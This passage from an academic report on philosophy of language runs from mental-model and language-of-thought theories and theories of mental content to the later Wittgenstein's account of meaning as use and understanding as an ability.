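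Mistakes provide further evidence. *An overview of the mental model theory* describes Johnson-Laird's "principle of truth", on which people save effort by representing only what is true in each possibility and leaving out what is false. Suppose that exactly one of the following statements about a hand of cards is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is not a king in the hand, there is an ace.

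Most people conclude that there is an ace. But one of the statements has to be false, and on the standard logical reading an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So whichever statement is false, there is no ace. If people imagine each statement as true and never as false, that would explain their mistake. Some of them may not understand "if" as logicians do, which would weaken the evidence but leave the mistake just as striking.

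All of this supports the causal claim that people often understand and reason by building models. It doesn't explain what makes the item in the brother's head represent a spoon, or what makes the arrangement a model of Anna's table rather than of another table laid the same way. Fowler, in *Mental models and meaning*, concludes that Johnson-Laird's own account of how models relate to the outside world fails.

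### Fodor's inner sentences

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) begins with the way psychologists explain what people do. Suppose Anna wants the cat out of the kitchen. She could push it out or rattle its bowl in the hall. She works out what would probably happen in each case, and rattles the bowl. If she compares the two outcomes, she must have some means of representing them before either happens. Fodor argued that English could not be this means in general, because infants and animals, who have no English, also weigh up what they see and what they might do. He concluded that thinking takes place in an inner language.

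On this hypothesis, Anna believes that the cat is on the mat if she has an inner sentence with that meaning and it functions as a belief in her thinking. If the same sentence functions as a desire, she wants the cat to be on the mat. The sentence has reusable parts, and Fodor later emphasized that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

Inner sentences are attractive because a machine can process them by their shape. For example, a machine can follow the rule that it may write down "P" whenever it has a sentence of the form "P and Q". It doesn't need to understand P or Q, yet this rule will never take it from a true sentence to a false one. Logicians had worked out many such rules, and the mathematician Alan Turing had shown how a simple machine could follow them. Fodor could therefore explain how a physical process in the brain might produce valid inferences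 without a little person inside who understands the sentences.

Summerfield's regress seems to threaten this theory too. Fodor held that a child who learns the word "cat" has to form a hypothesis about which things the word applies to, and needs an inner language to form it in. She would then seem to need a further language in which to learn and understand the inner one. Fodor replied that the inner language is innate, so she never had to learn it, and that she doesn't have to interpret it.

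Fodor's model for this was the computer. A programmer writes instructions in a programming language, and another program translates them into machine code, which is patterns of ones and zeros. Machine code needs no further translation, because engineers have built the circuits so that the pattern for "add" makes them add. The processor doesn't read the pattern as a cook reads a recipe. In his view, inner sentences likewise have their effects because of how the brain is built, and nothing in the brain reads them.

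The answer stops the regress of interpreters, since it relies on a process that involves no interpreter. The claim of innateness is harder to accept, though. A child can learn the word "carburettor", and if she must already have the means to think of carburettors, evolution seems to have provided those means long before carburettors existed. Fodor was more willing to accept such consequences than most of his readers were.

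Running a sentence is also not the same as meaning something by it. Fodor himself pointed out in 1978 that a computer simulating a war and a computer playing chess could go through the same machine states. Someone who knew everything about how the machine ran still couldn't tell whether it was about tanks or bishops. Wittgenstein had noticed a related problem in the early 1930s, as Raleigh explains, when he considered the pianola, a piano that plays itself from a punched paper roll. The meaning of the holes can't simply be the notes they produce, because a pianola in bad repair produces hisses and bangs. If we answer that only a pianola in good condition counts, we have already assumed that we know which notes are right.

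The American philosopher John Searle pressed the objection hardest. He imagined himself in a closed room with English rules for matching strings of Chinese characters to other strings. In Moisl's account, people outside pass in questions and get sensible answers, although Searle understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for meaning. He allowed that we can talk of a thermostat as "wanting" to keep a room warm, but held that any meaning in its workings comes from us. Fodor agreed that processing symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning, but thought that the right causal connections with the world could supply the rest.

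### What makes an inner symbol stand for cats

Anna once mistook a folded jumper for the cat. Suppose she has an inner symbol for cats, CAT, and the jumper triggered it. If she made a mistake, CAT still stood for cats then. A theory of content has to explain why it did, without assuming that we already know what CAT means.

The simplest causal theory is that a symbol stands for whatever causes it, as smoke is a sign of fire. But if a jumper in dim light caused Anna to think CAT, then CAT means "cat or jumper in dim light", and she was right. The theory therefore makes error impossible, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem.

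Fodor's solution was "asymmetric dependence". Jumpers sometimes set off CAT only because cats do. If cats had no tendency to set it off, a cat-like jumper would have none either. But with better lighting, jumpers would stop setting off CAT while cats still would. So the connection with jumpers depends on the connection with cats, and not the other way round. For Fodor, the symbol stands for the things whose connection with it doesn't depend on its other connections, and it is an error when anything else sets it off.

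This is an elegant way to separate mistakes from correct uses, but critics ask what makes the dependence hold. The obvious explanation, that Anna uses CAT to think about cats and is sometimes fooled by things that look like them, takes the meaning of CAT for granted. Fodor could reply that the dependence only has to exist, whatever the reason for it. Another difficulty is that cats set off CAT through their appearance. If they stopped looking like that, they might no longer set it off, so perhaps CAT stands for a certain look. Fodor answered that no single look is involved, since Anna can also recognise a cat by its miaow, its fur or a half-eaten mouse. Raleigh raises the broader worry that people can think about future things, things that never existed and abstract things such as numbers, none of which has any causal connection with the thinker.

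The American philosopher Ruth Millikan used biology to explain the difference between correct and incorrect. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say something is wrong with it. Millikan applied the idea to signs. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near, so the slap means danger. It means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because an occasional escape from a wolf makes up for many unnecessary dives.

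On this theory, Anna's CAT can fail at its function as a heart can, which explains how error is possible. But it is hard to say exactly which function a symbol has. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies in its natural home. The state that sets off its tongue could be about flies, food or small dark moving things. Each answer fits the same evolutionary history, but whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on which is right. Millikan chose food, because that is what the frog's digestion needed for the snapping to be of use. Others prefer what the frog's eye can detect. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment made a separate objection famous. In it, lightning in a swamp creates an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory he would have no thoughts, although he would talk just like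 the original. Millikan accepted this result. It would probably trouble her opponents less if function also settled which rule a speaker is following, but whether it does is also disputed.

The remaining approach explains content by structure and is the closest to the *Tractatus*. According to Robert Cummins, an inner representation represents whatever shares its structure, as a map shares the structure of a town. He attributed error to how a thinker applies the representation. A tourist who uses an accurate map of Lyon in Paris will get lost. Likewise, Anna's inner model correctly represents a room with a cat on the mat. She was wrong because she applied it to a kitchen with only a jumper on the mat. This is very like Wittgenstein's account of a false picture.

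But shared structure is too easy to find. Three toys in a row share a structure with three cars in a street, three arrivals ordered by time and three prices ordered by size. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out, against Russell, that any collection with enough members will match a given structure if we are free to choose the relations between them. Structural resemblance also holds in both directions, yet Paris does not represent its map. For the two lawyers with identical toys, too, something besides structure had to settle the method of projection.

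Nicholas Shea proposed in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system uses it to carry out its tasks. In his main example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the maze. The pattern also matches countless other things, but the rat uses its match with the maze to choose a route. If an experimenter blocks a passage overnight, the rat may follow the old connections into a dead end, and we can then say that its map was wrong. Shea explains the rat's tasks by evolution, learning and what has kept the animal alive, so his theory combines structure with function.

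*The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds on Craik, gives prediction a similar role. It treats mental representations as idealised models that share structure with their targets and whose main purpose is to predict. This gives an especially natural account of how a representation can be wrong, because predictions can fail. When Anna bends down to stroke the cat and feels wool, she finds out that her model of the kitchen was wrong.

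Of the three approaches, structural correspondence combined with function seems to give the best account of maps and models, but it is harder to see how to extend it to every sentence. Shea meant his theory mainly to cover states such as the rat's map rather than a person's conscious beliefs. A brain could easily have a structure that matches the layout of a kitchen, but it is much less clear what structure would match "cats are treacherous" or "nobody has fed the cat". Fodor's inner sentences can express such things without difficulty because their symbols need not resemble anything, but he then needs the causal theory to explain what the symbols stand for.

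### What understanding is on this view

Suppose Anna calls out "the cat is on the mat" and her brother understands her. If Fodor is right, he forms an inner sentence with the same meaning. If Johnson-Laird is right, he builds a model with a cat and a mat in it. Either way, he can compute with the result to work out that an animal is on the mat and that the sofa is free, and if he wants to feed the cat, he knows where to take the bowl.

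He needs both the representation and the ability to compute with it. A schoolboy who has memorised a Latin sentence perfectly doesn't understand it if he can draw no conclusions from it. If Anna's brother thinks she means the neighbours' cat, he may draw all the usual conclusions about mats and sofas and still misunderstand her, because his representation is of the wrong animal.

Defenders of this view can explain several ordinary facts about understanding. People often understand a remark instantly, before they act on it, if they ever do. They can also understand new sentences by combining representations they already have for the parts. And a person who cannot speak or move may understand everything a nurse says.

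It is less clear how much a person must be able to compute. A three-year-old who hears that the cat is on the mat can go and find it, but she may not realise that the mat is therefore under the cat. A vet can draw many more conclusions than Anna's brother can. Yet it would be odd to say that the child doesn't understand the sentence, or that the vet does and the brother doesn't. A defender could reply that all three have the same representation and differ only in what they can do with it. But if Shea is right that what a representation stands for depends partly on what its owner does with it, the defender can't treat the representation and its use as entirely separate.

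## The later Wittgenstein: meaning as use

Wittgenstein gradually stopped looking for a representation behind the use of a sign. When he returned to Cambridge in January 1929, after about ten years in which he had worked as a schoolteacher, a gardener and an architect, he was still trying to repair the *Tractatus*, starting with a problem about colours.

### Red and green

In the *Tractatus*, elementary propositions are independent, so the truth of one never settles the truth of another. But if a point in your field of vision is red, it isn't green. Wittgenstein knew this when he wrote the book, and concluded that "this point is red" could not be elementary. He expected a full analysis to show that it includes "not green". "This point is red and green" would then be an ordinary contradiction, like "it's raining and it isn't".

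In a 1923 review, the young Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey attacked the claim in the *Tractatus* that only contradictions are impossible. A point cannot be two colours at once, but, as Matthias Unterhuber explains in *Sraffa's Impact on Wittgenstein*, this impossibility seems to come from the nature of space, time and matter. Nobody had shown that it was a contradiction.

In 1929 Wittgenstein, in *Some Remarks on Logical Form*, looked for the missing analysis and decided that there wasn't one. He considered properties that come in degrees, such as temperature and brightness. If we say that it is eighty degrees outside, we have already told the listener that it is not ninety. He had once thought that a statement of degree was like a list of what is in one's pocket: a penny, a shilling, two keys and nothing else. Let E(b) say that a lamp has one unit of brightness. On the list theory,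 we would describe a lamp with two units by saying "E(b) and E(b)". But saying the same thing twice adds nothing, so this describes a lamp with only one unit. We could instead label the units b′ and b″ and say that the lamp has both. But then a lamp with a single unit must have either b′ or b″, and it is absurd to ask which.

So statements of degree have no simpler statements inside them, yet they exclude one another. Wittgenstein thought that colours were in the same position. His own letters were R and B, but red and green will do:

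| This point is red | This point is green | This point is red and green |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | no such possibility |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

If "red and green" were a contradiction, the first row would stay in the table with "false" at the end. Wittgenstein rejected this too, because the row would still present being both colours as a possibility. The row has to be removed, which leaves three combinations of truth and falsity. Two independent propositions have four, so these two are not independent. (The number of truth-functions we can build from them also drops, from sixteen to eight.) He compared the case to "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair", where the chair has room for only one person.

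A truth table alone doesn't determine which rows to cross out; we also need rules specific to colour words. Wittgenstein soon generalised the point. He had compared a proposition to a ruler laid against reality, but now he said that we lay a whole system of propositions against reality at once, like all the marks on a ruler. Anyone who reads off that a rod is five feet long knows without looking again that it isn't four.

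The colour problem is compatible with the idea that sentences are models. The lawyer's toy taxi can't be in two places on the table at once either, and her model still works. But the problem does refute the claim that all logical connections come from truth tables over independent propositions. It also makes it hard to believe that "red" gets its meaning from a link with one thing, regardless of other words, because learning "red" includes learning that red excludes green.

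### Sraffa's gesture

In the preface to *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein thanks Ramsey for his criticism, but he thanks Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge, even more, crediting him with the stimulus for the book's most important ideas. The famous story about Wittgenstein and Sraffa comes from a memoir by Norman Malcolm, which Language Log's *What is the logical form of that?* quotes at length. They were on a train, Malcolm thought, and Wittgenstein was insisting that a proposition must have the same logical form as what it describes. Sraffa brushed the underside of his chin with his fingertips, a Neapolitan gesture of something like contempt, and asked what the logical form of *that* was.

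The story is second-hand, and accounts of it differ. Wittgenstein told another friend, Georg Henrik von Wright, that Sraffa had asked about the gesture's "grammar". The economist Amartya Sen, who knew Sraffa well, asked him about it in the 1950s. Sen (2014) recalls in *Sraffa's Constructive Scepticism* that Sraffa could not remember any such occasion, and said he had argued with Wittgenstein so much that his fingertips "did not need to do much talking".

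The choice between "logical form" and "grammar" affects the date. "Grammar" was Wittgenstein's word in the early 1930s for the rules of a language, and by then he had already given up much of the *Tractatus*. The record of his meetings with Sraffa fits the later date a little better. De Iaco (2018), in *A list of meetings between Wittgenstein and Sraffa*, found more than 240 meetings in their pocket diaries, starting in February 1929, but they met regularly only from 1931.

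The gesture is a weaker argument than its reputation suggests. Unterhuber notes that Wittgenstein could have replied that it expresses a feeling and describes nothing, so a theory of propositions need not cover it. Still, Wittgenstein understood the gesture without the help of a matching arrangement of parts, and to do so he had to know how people in Naples use it.

Wittgenstein said that the main thing he got from Sraffa was an "anthropological" way of looking at problems. Sinha (2021), in *Sraffa and Wittgenstein*, thinks he was moved by Sraffa's steady criticism of theories that rest on mental processes. Wittgenstein argues in this spirit in a letter to Sraffa from March 1934, published by De Iaco (2019) in *Wittgenstein to Sraffa*. He writes that designing new clothes is part of what we *call* a change of taste. He is responding to the common explanation that fashions change because taste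 changes, which treats taste as a mental source of the new clothes. But since Wittgenstein is making the point to Sraffa, the letter can't show which of them learned it from the other.

### Brooms and chessboards

The *Tractatus* had argued that names must in the end stand for things without parts, because a thing with parts might fall apart, and its name would then lose its meaning. The *Investigations* rejects the assumption that a name loses its meaning when its bearer no longer exists. When Mr N. N. dies, his name keeps its meaning, since "Mr N. N. is dead" makes sense.

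Wittgenstein then asks what "without parts" was supposed to mean. The simple parts of a chair might be pieces of wood, or molecules, or atoms. A chessboard seems obviously composed of thirty-two white and thirty-two black squares, but we could also say that it is composed of two colours and a pattern of squares. We can't answer "is it composite?" until someone tells us what kind of composition they mean. He compares the question to one that a boy puzzled over, whether the verb "to sleep" means something active or passive.

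He also invents a small language that the old theory fits, in which strings of letters describe patterns of coloured squares. "RRBGGGRWW" gives three rows of three: red, red, black; green, green, green; red, white, white. Sentences in this language are arrangements of names, and the squares are the simple things. But they are simple because the language has no way of dividing them, and a speaker of another language might describe each square as two rectangles. He says it is unclear whether the pattern has nine elements or four, and that it doesn't matter as long as nobody misunderstands.

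Wittgenstein thinks it had seemed that some things *must* exist if language was to work because we use certain things as samples. People checked other lengths against the metre bar in Paris, and he claims that we can say of it neither that it is a metre long nor that it isn't. We couldn't play that game of measuring without such a sample, and we mistake this for a deep fact about the world. Saul Kripke later objected that the bar obviously had a length, and would have had a different one if somebody had heated it. Kripke seems to be right about the bar, but Wittgenstein's explanation of the "must" can be correct without his odd claim about its length.

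The remark about the broom is directed against the method of analysis in the *Tractatus*, which turned "the taxi is in Paris" into statements about the body, the chassis and the bolts. By the same method, "My broom is in the corner" should mean that the stick and the brush are in the corner and the stick is fixed in the brush. But someone who asks for "the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it" will only puzzle the person he asks. A defender of analysis can reply that it was meant to state what has to be true if the sentence is, not what the speaker has in mind. Wittgenstein partly agrees, since he allows that asking for the broom and asking for its parts achieve the same thing, but he denies that the longer request reveals what the shorter one meant all along.

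### Apples, slabs and tools

The *Investigations* opens with a passage in which Augustine remembers learning to talk. His elders named things and moved towards them, and he worked out which sound went with which thing. Wittgenstein finds in this a general picture of language in which words name objects and sentences are combinations of names. The *Tractatus* defines an elementary proposition in almost the same way.

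Wittgenstein uses a shopping trip to challenge the idea that every word names an object. Someone hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a chart with a patch of colour beside it, and then recites the numbers up to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each one. He does something different with each word. We could insist that "five" also names an object, the number five, but this wouldn't help the shopkeeper or anyone who wanted to know what he does with the word.

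Wittgenstein's next example is a language for which Augustine's description is right. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks us to imagine that this is the whole language of a tribe. He calls it a language-game, and uses the same term for any stretch of speech together with the activities it belongs to.

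Wittgenstein then extends the builders' language. The builder shows a colour sample, says "d—slab—there", and points to a place. The assistant counts "a, b, c, d" and carries one slab of that colour there for each letter. We can say that "slab" stands for a kind of stone, "d" for a number and "there" for a place, but the uses of these words remain as different as before. Wittgenstein compares words to the tools in a toolbox. Someone might claim that all tools modify something and, when asked about the ruler, answer that it modifies our knowledge of a thing's length. This answer protects the claim from the counterexample, but we learn nothing about rulers from it.

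Whole sentences differ in use as well. "Five slabs" may be an order or a report, perhaps in the same tone of voice, and the difference lies in what the speaker and hearer go on to do. A picture of a boxer can show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. With the same arrangement of toys, the lawyer might be saying what happened, asking a witness whether it happened, or teaching her pupils how to present a case. So even where a sentence is a model, the model alone doesn't determine what someone is saying with it.

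The *Tractatus* left unclear how anyone learns their first words. Wittgenstein now takes up the question and argues that pointing can't be enough. If I point at two nuts and say "that is called 'two'", a learner may think I am naming those nuts. "This is the king" helps a beginner at chess only if she already knows what a piece in a game is. He says Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country and already had a language, just not the local one. Fodor quoted this remark in *The Language of Thought* and replied that Augustine was right, because the child does already have a language.

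Wittgenstein instead describes language learning as training. The builders' children learn to fetch slabs, to say the words as they do so, and to react to what others say. Adults also point at slabs, but what the pointing teaches depends on the rest of the training. With different training, the same pointing could have taught the children to smash a slab whenever they heard the word. The *Investigations* doesn't try to settle whether such training could succeed with a child who had no inner language, which is partly an empirical question.

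### What "use" covers

In remark 43, his best-known sentence on the subject, Wittgenstein writes that for a large class of cases in which we employ the word "meaning", though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language." The exceptions are other uses of the word "meaning", as when we say that clouds mean rain or that a friendship means a lot to someone. He is not exempting certain words that have a meaning without a use.

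"Use" covers much more than the moment of speaking. Whether someone pointing at a blue vase is pointing out its colour or its shape depends on what came before and what comes after, not on the finger or any special feeling. Similarly, pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only within a game of chess. The use of a word also includes how people learn it and how they correct mistakes. In the language of coloured squares, a speaker may say "R" when looking at a black square. This doesn't make "R" apply to that square, because use includes the way speakers correct themselves and one another, as well as what they say. Wittgenstein thinks we could recognise someone correcting a slip of the tongue even in a language we didn't know.

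A word's use also includes the purpose of saying it. A visitor to a village might note exactly when people say a certain word as they hand round the bread, and still not know whether they are saying grace, giving thanks or naming a price.

How often people use a word is separate from what it means. Anna says "cat" far more often in a week when the cat is missing, but the word means what it meant the week before. A perfect record of how often people said "R", and in front of which squares, would count mistakes together with correct uses. To tell them apart, we need to know what speakers treat as a mistake. What makes them right to treat it as one is the rule-following problem, which the report returns to later.

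### Games

After sixty-odd remarks about language-games, Wittgenstein imagines a critic complaining that Wittgenstein has never said what a language-game is. The *Tractatus* claimed to give the general form of every proposition. He now refuses to give any such general account, and explains why by asking what all games have in common.

Wittgenstein argues that games share no single common feature, only a network of overlapping similarities. He calls these family resemblances, because they are like the similarities of build, eyes and gait among members of a family. A child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses, and people play patience without competing against anyone. Chess and tennis take different skills, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no fibre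 runs through its whole length.

The word "game" also has no sharp boundary. We can draw one for a special purpose, but nobody needed one to use the word. Frege had said that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein answers that "stand roughly there" is a perfectly good instruction. This removes one of the main premises of his earlier argument for simple objects, that every sentence must be definitely true or false in every possible situation. Hopkins points to remark 81, where Wittgenstein admits he once thought that anyone who means a sentence is operating a calculus with definite rules.

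Critics have challenged the example of games. Everything resembles everything else in some way, so resemblance alone can't explain why we call chess a game and not a wedding. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits also claimed to have found the definition that Wittgenstein said didn't exist. Playing a game, roughly, is voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, hit the ball with clubs when they could carry it to the hole. Suits had to deny that ring-a-ring-a-roses is a game, which many people will think is wrong. But even if his definition were perfect, people had used the word "game" competently for centuries without it, which is all Wittgenstein's argument requires.

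### How new was it, and is it a theory?

Wittgenstein already connected meaning with use in his early writing. In September 1916 he wrote in a notebook that the way language signifies is mirrored in its use. The *Tractatus* says that we recognise what a sign symbolises by looking at how people use it, and that a sign without a use has no meaning. These remarks resemble the *Investigations*, but in the *Tractatus* a name has meaning because it stands for an object, and its use shows us which object that is. By the 1930s Wittgenstein no longer thought that use had to mirror anything, and he had come to the idea that use might be enough for meaning.

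Readers still disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant this as a theory. He often said that philosophers should describe language, not explain it. Nielsen (2025), in *What Wittgenstein did and what He Said*, distinguishes a "grammatical" school of interpretation, led by Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, from a "therapeutic" one that goes back to Stanley Cavell. Hacker thinks Wittgenstein corrected an error by pointing out that to know what a word means is to know its use, as our ordinary ways of talking about meaning show. Oskari Kuusela denies that Wittgenstein advanced any thesis about language. On Kuusela's reading, as McGinn (2024) describes it in *Frege and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, the builders' game is an object of comparison, which we set beside our own speech to bring out some feature of our speech, without claiming that all speech is a game with rules.

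Kuusela's reading suits the cautious wording of remark 43, and McGinn accepts much of it. Yet she concludes that there is nothing to meaning beyond a sign and its use, which is hard to read as anything but a claim about what meaning is. Nielsen usefully warns against trusting Wittgenstein's descriptions of his own method. More than half of what Wittgenstein wrote between 1929 and 1944 was about mathematics, including Gödel's theorems, where a reminder of how people ordinarily talk is of little help.

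Wittgenstein is probably best read as making claims about meaning without building them into a theory. Someone who offers only comparisons is safe from counterexamples, but cannot tell us which facts about Anna make her words mean what they do. Several later philosophers wanted to identify those facts.

### Sellars, Brandom and Horwich

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed the comparison with games by describing moves into language, within it and out of it. Anna looks through the window and says "it's raining", which is a move from the world into language. From "it's raining" she goes on to "the streets will be wet", a move from one sentence to another. Then she says "I'll take an umbrella" and takes one, which brings her back to the world. For Sellars, a word's meaning is the part it plays in such moves. When we say that the German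 word "rot" means red, he argues, we are classifying it as a word that does in German the job "red" does in English, rather than relating it to some further object.

Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of what speakers commit themselves to and what they are entitled to say. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), to assert something is to take on a commitment. If Anna says that the cat is on the mat, she is also committed to the claim that an animal is on the mat, whether or not she has thought of it. Her brother may ask how she knows. If she can say that she is looking at it, she is entitled to her claim, and he may repeat it on her authority. Otherwise, he can refuse to accept it. Some commitments rule out entitlement to others, so Anna can't also be entitled to say that the cat is in the garden. To understand a claim is to be able to keep score of what it commits people to, what entitles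 them to it and what it excludes. The exclusion of green by red, which ruined the *Tractatus*'s account of elementary propositions, thus becomes part of the meaning of "red".

In *Meaning* (1998), Paul Horwich proposed that each word has one basic regularity of use, which explains everything else that people do with it. For "and", the regularity is the tendency to accept "p and q" exactly when one accepts both "p" and "q". For "red", it is roughly the tendency to accept "that is red" when looking at something that clearly is. Horwich's account does not rely on obligations or scorekeeping.

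This gives Horwich a reply to the worry that Anna and her brother mean different things by "cat" because only she thinks that cats are treacherous. He can say that Anna's opinion is not basic, because the basic regularity for "cat", together with some unhappy experiences, explains it. Her brother has the same regularity but hasn't had those experiences, so they mean the same thing by "cat" and really do disagree.

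The proposal is clear but easy to doubt. "And" is the simplest case for it. If Wittgenstein was right about "game", there may be no single regularity behind our use of that word, only many overlapping ones, and Horwich would have to treat their combination as the basic fact. Brandom worries instead that a regularity describes what people tend to accept, but not what they *ought* to accept, given what they mean.

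### Using a word without understanding it

People can apparently use a word properly without understanding it. A child in church may say "amen" at the right moment every time and have no idea what it means. Wittgenstein raised this problem himself in passages from the early 1930s that McGinn discusses. He asks whether he might know how people use a word and yet follow it without understanding, as we follow the singing of birds. He briefly considers whether understanding is something else, a feeling "in one's breast", but replies that words have to mesh with his own life, and that their use is a part of life.

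The reply is, in effect, that the objector has described too little of the use. The child can say "amen" on cue, but can't explain it, can't tell whether it would be a suitable answer to a question, and wouldn't understand someone who said "amen to that" at a meeting. Locke's parrot can do even less. If it squawks "red" at red things, it makes Sellars's move into language, but it infers nothing from what it has said and doesn't act on it. Brandom would add that the parrot isn't committed to anything, since nobody can hold it responsible for what it says.

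This answers the examples well, but each time someone produces a case of use without understanding, a defender can stretch "use" to include whatever was missing. The claim that meaning is use then can't be wrong, just as "all tools modify something" can't be wrong if "modify" is stretched to fit every tool. Sellars, Brandom and Horwich are less open to this problem than Wittgenstein because they say in advance what counts as use, though they risk someone meeting all their conditions without understanding a word.

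### New sentences

The second objection is that sentences get their meaning from their words, and uses don't seem to combine in the way this requires. Hardly anyone has ever used "the baker hid the taxi under a haystack", so it has no established use that could be its meaning. A use theorist must say that its use follows from the uses of "baker", "hid" and the rest. Fodor and Lepore made this objection to theories of conceptual role, and "pet fish" is a standard example. People who hear "pet" tend to think of something furry, and people who hear "fish" may think of a cod. On hearing "pet fish" they think of a goldfish, which we couldn't have predicted from the uses of the two words separately.

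One reply is that thinking of goldfish comes from knowing what people keep in bowls and has nothing to do with the meaning of "pet fish". This is surely correct, but the use theorist must still say which parts of a word's use do belong to its meaning. Horwich's answer is his basic regularities. He also makes the bolder claim that for a sentence to have a certain meaning is just for it to be put together in a certain way out of words with certain meanings. Use has to explain the meanings of the words, but no further fact about the sentence's own use is needed. This easily explains why a new sentence has a meaning. Some critics find the explanation too easy, because it doesn't show how a speaker gets from the regularities for six or seven words to knowing when it would be right to say the whole sentence.

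Brandom instead starts with whole sentences, because only a whole sentence can be used to make a move in the game, and then asks what difference a word makes to them. If we replace "cat" with "animal" in "there is a cat on the mat", the new sentence follows from the old one, and the same holds for many other sentences. The word "cat" contributes this pattern of replacements, which extends to sentences that nobody has used yet.

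A hint of this approach appears in the *Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines a foreigner who has often heard "Bring me a slab!" and takes it for one long word. He says it is four words for us because our language also contains "Hand me a slab", "Bring him a slab" and "Bring two slabs". The speaker need not think of these other sentences, as long as she has mastered a language in which they are possible. That may well be what the structure of a sentence consists in, but it doesn't explain what goes on in a speaker who can produce all of them. The builders' original language doesn't help explain this either, because every call in it is a single word.

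## The later Wittgenstein on understanding: an ability, not an inner process

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein argued that it is misleading to treat what goes on in a speaker as the important part of speech and the words as only its outward trace. He also examined why this view comes naturally.

### Dead signs and a living mind

If someone is told "fetch me a red flower from that meadow", how does she know from the word "red" which flower to bring? One answer is that she carries a red image in her mind and compares the flowers with it. Speech then seems to consist of handling signs, which are dead in themselves, and understanding them, which happens in the mind and gives them life. The mind begins to look like a very strange mechanism, because a man can think of a friend who is thousands of miles away, or dead, and no ordinary mechanism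 seems able to reach someone who isn't there.

Wittgenstein's test is to replace the mental image with a visible one. Suppose the listener carries a card on which the word "red" stands beside a red patch. She can find the word on the card and look for a flower that matches the patch. The card does everything the image was supposed to do, but nobody would say that the paint gives the word its meaning. The patch is just another sign that she has to know how to use, and an imagined patch seems more powerful only because it is hidden.

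Besides, people usually just walk up to a red flower and pick it. If the order were "imagine a red patch", nobody would suppose that the listener must first imagine a red patch to use as a sample.

Wittgenstein concludes that if we had to name the life of a sign, we would have to say it was the sign's use. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the use as if it were an object existing alongside the sign. In the *Investigations* he compares this to thinking of money and the cow it buys, instead of money and its use.

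Modern defenders of inner symbols can reply that an inner symbol gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking, so nobody needs to look at it or interpret it. Proudfoot and Copeland object, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, that if a role is enough to make a symbol meaningful, then spoken words have roles too and don't need to get their meaning from anything inner. This is a good objection to the view that inner symbols explain what meaning is, but it leaves open whether they explain how people manage to use words so well.

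### Why he calls the puzzle a muddle

Wittgenstein says that what strikes us as strange about thinking is "a muddle felt as a problem", not an effect that we can't explain. He compares thinking with an amoeba, which puts out arms to take in food and splits into two creatures like itself. Someone who watches it might say that protoplasm must be very odd stuff, since no machine behaves like that, and biologists can investigate this by finding out how the amoeba works. We are tempted to treat thinking in the same way, as a process with remarkable effects in a medium that nobody yet understands.

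Suppose that Anna is thinking of her dead grandmother, and that a physiologist can trace every event in Anna's brain and explain every word she says. If we were puzzled about how she can think of someone who no longer exists, this explanation wouldn't help. Perhaps we imagine that thinking of a person is like taking hold of them, which nobody can do to the dead. We would resolve the puzzle by looking at how we use the words "thinking of her grandmother". If we ask Anna whom she has in mind, she gives a name or says "the woman who taught me to knit", and her grandmother doesn't have to be present for her to do this.

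Wittgenstein allows that psychologists may build a model of the mind, much as physicists once built mechanical models of the ether, and that it may have to be very complicated. But he says the problems it raises belong to natural science and don't interest him. He also imagines a man who watches his own brain in a mirror while he thinks and discovers which brain events go with which thoughts. This would give a sense to the claim that thoughts take place in the head. But the man would be observing two things that occur together, and Wittgenstein thinks it would be nonsense to ask which of them was the thought itself.

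Wittgenstein may be too quick to treat the whole puzzle as a confusion. It is reasonable to ask what makes Anna's thought a thought about her grandmother rather than about a great-aunt who looked just like her, and Fodor and Millikan tried to answer such questions. But their answers too relied on more than a list of events in her brain.

### "Now I can go on"

We often seem to grasp the meaning of a word in a flash, although we use the word over many years. Wittgenstein examines what happens at such moments, beginning at remark 143 of the *Investigations* with a pupil who is learning to write the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

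At first the teacher may guide the pupil's hand, but eventually the pupil has to write the numbers by himself. If he writes them at random, the teaching may end there. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are inclined to say that he has understood wrongly, though there is no sharp line between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that in the end he gets it right. One success in a hundred attempts isn't enough for us to say he has mastered the system, but Wittgenstein says that nobody can name the point at which he has continued far enough.

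An objector says that understanding a series can't consist in writing its numbers up to some point, because writing them only applies the understanding, which is the state the writing comes from. Wittgenstein suspects that the objector is thinking of a formula from which the series follows. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, so we still have to see what the pupil does with it.

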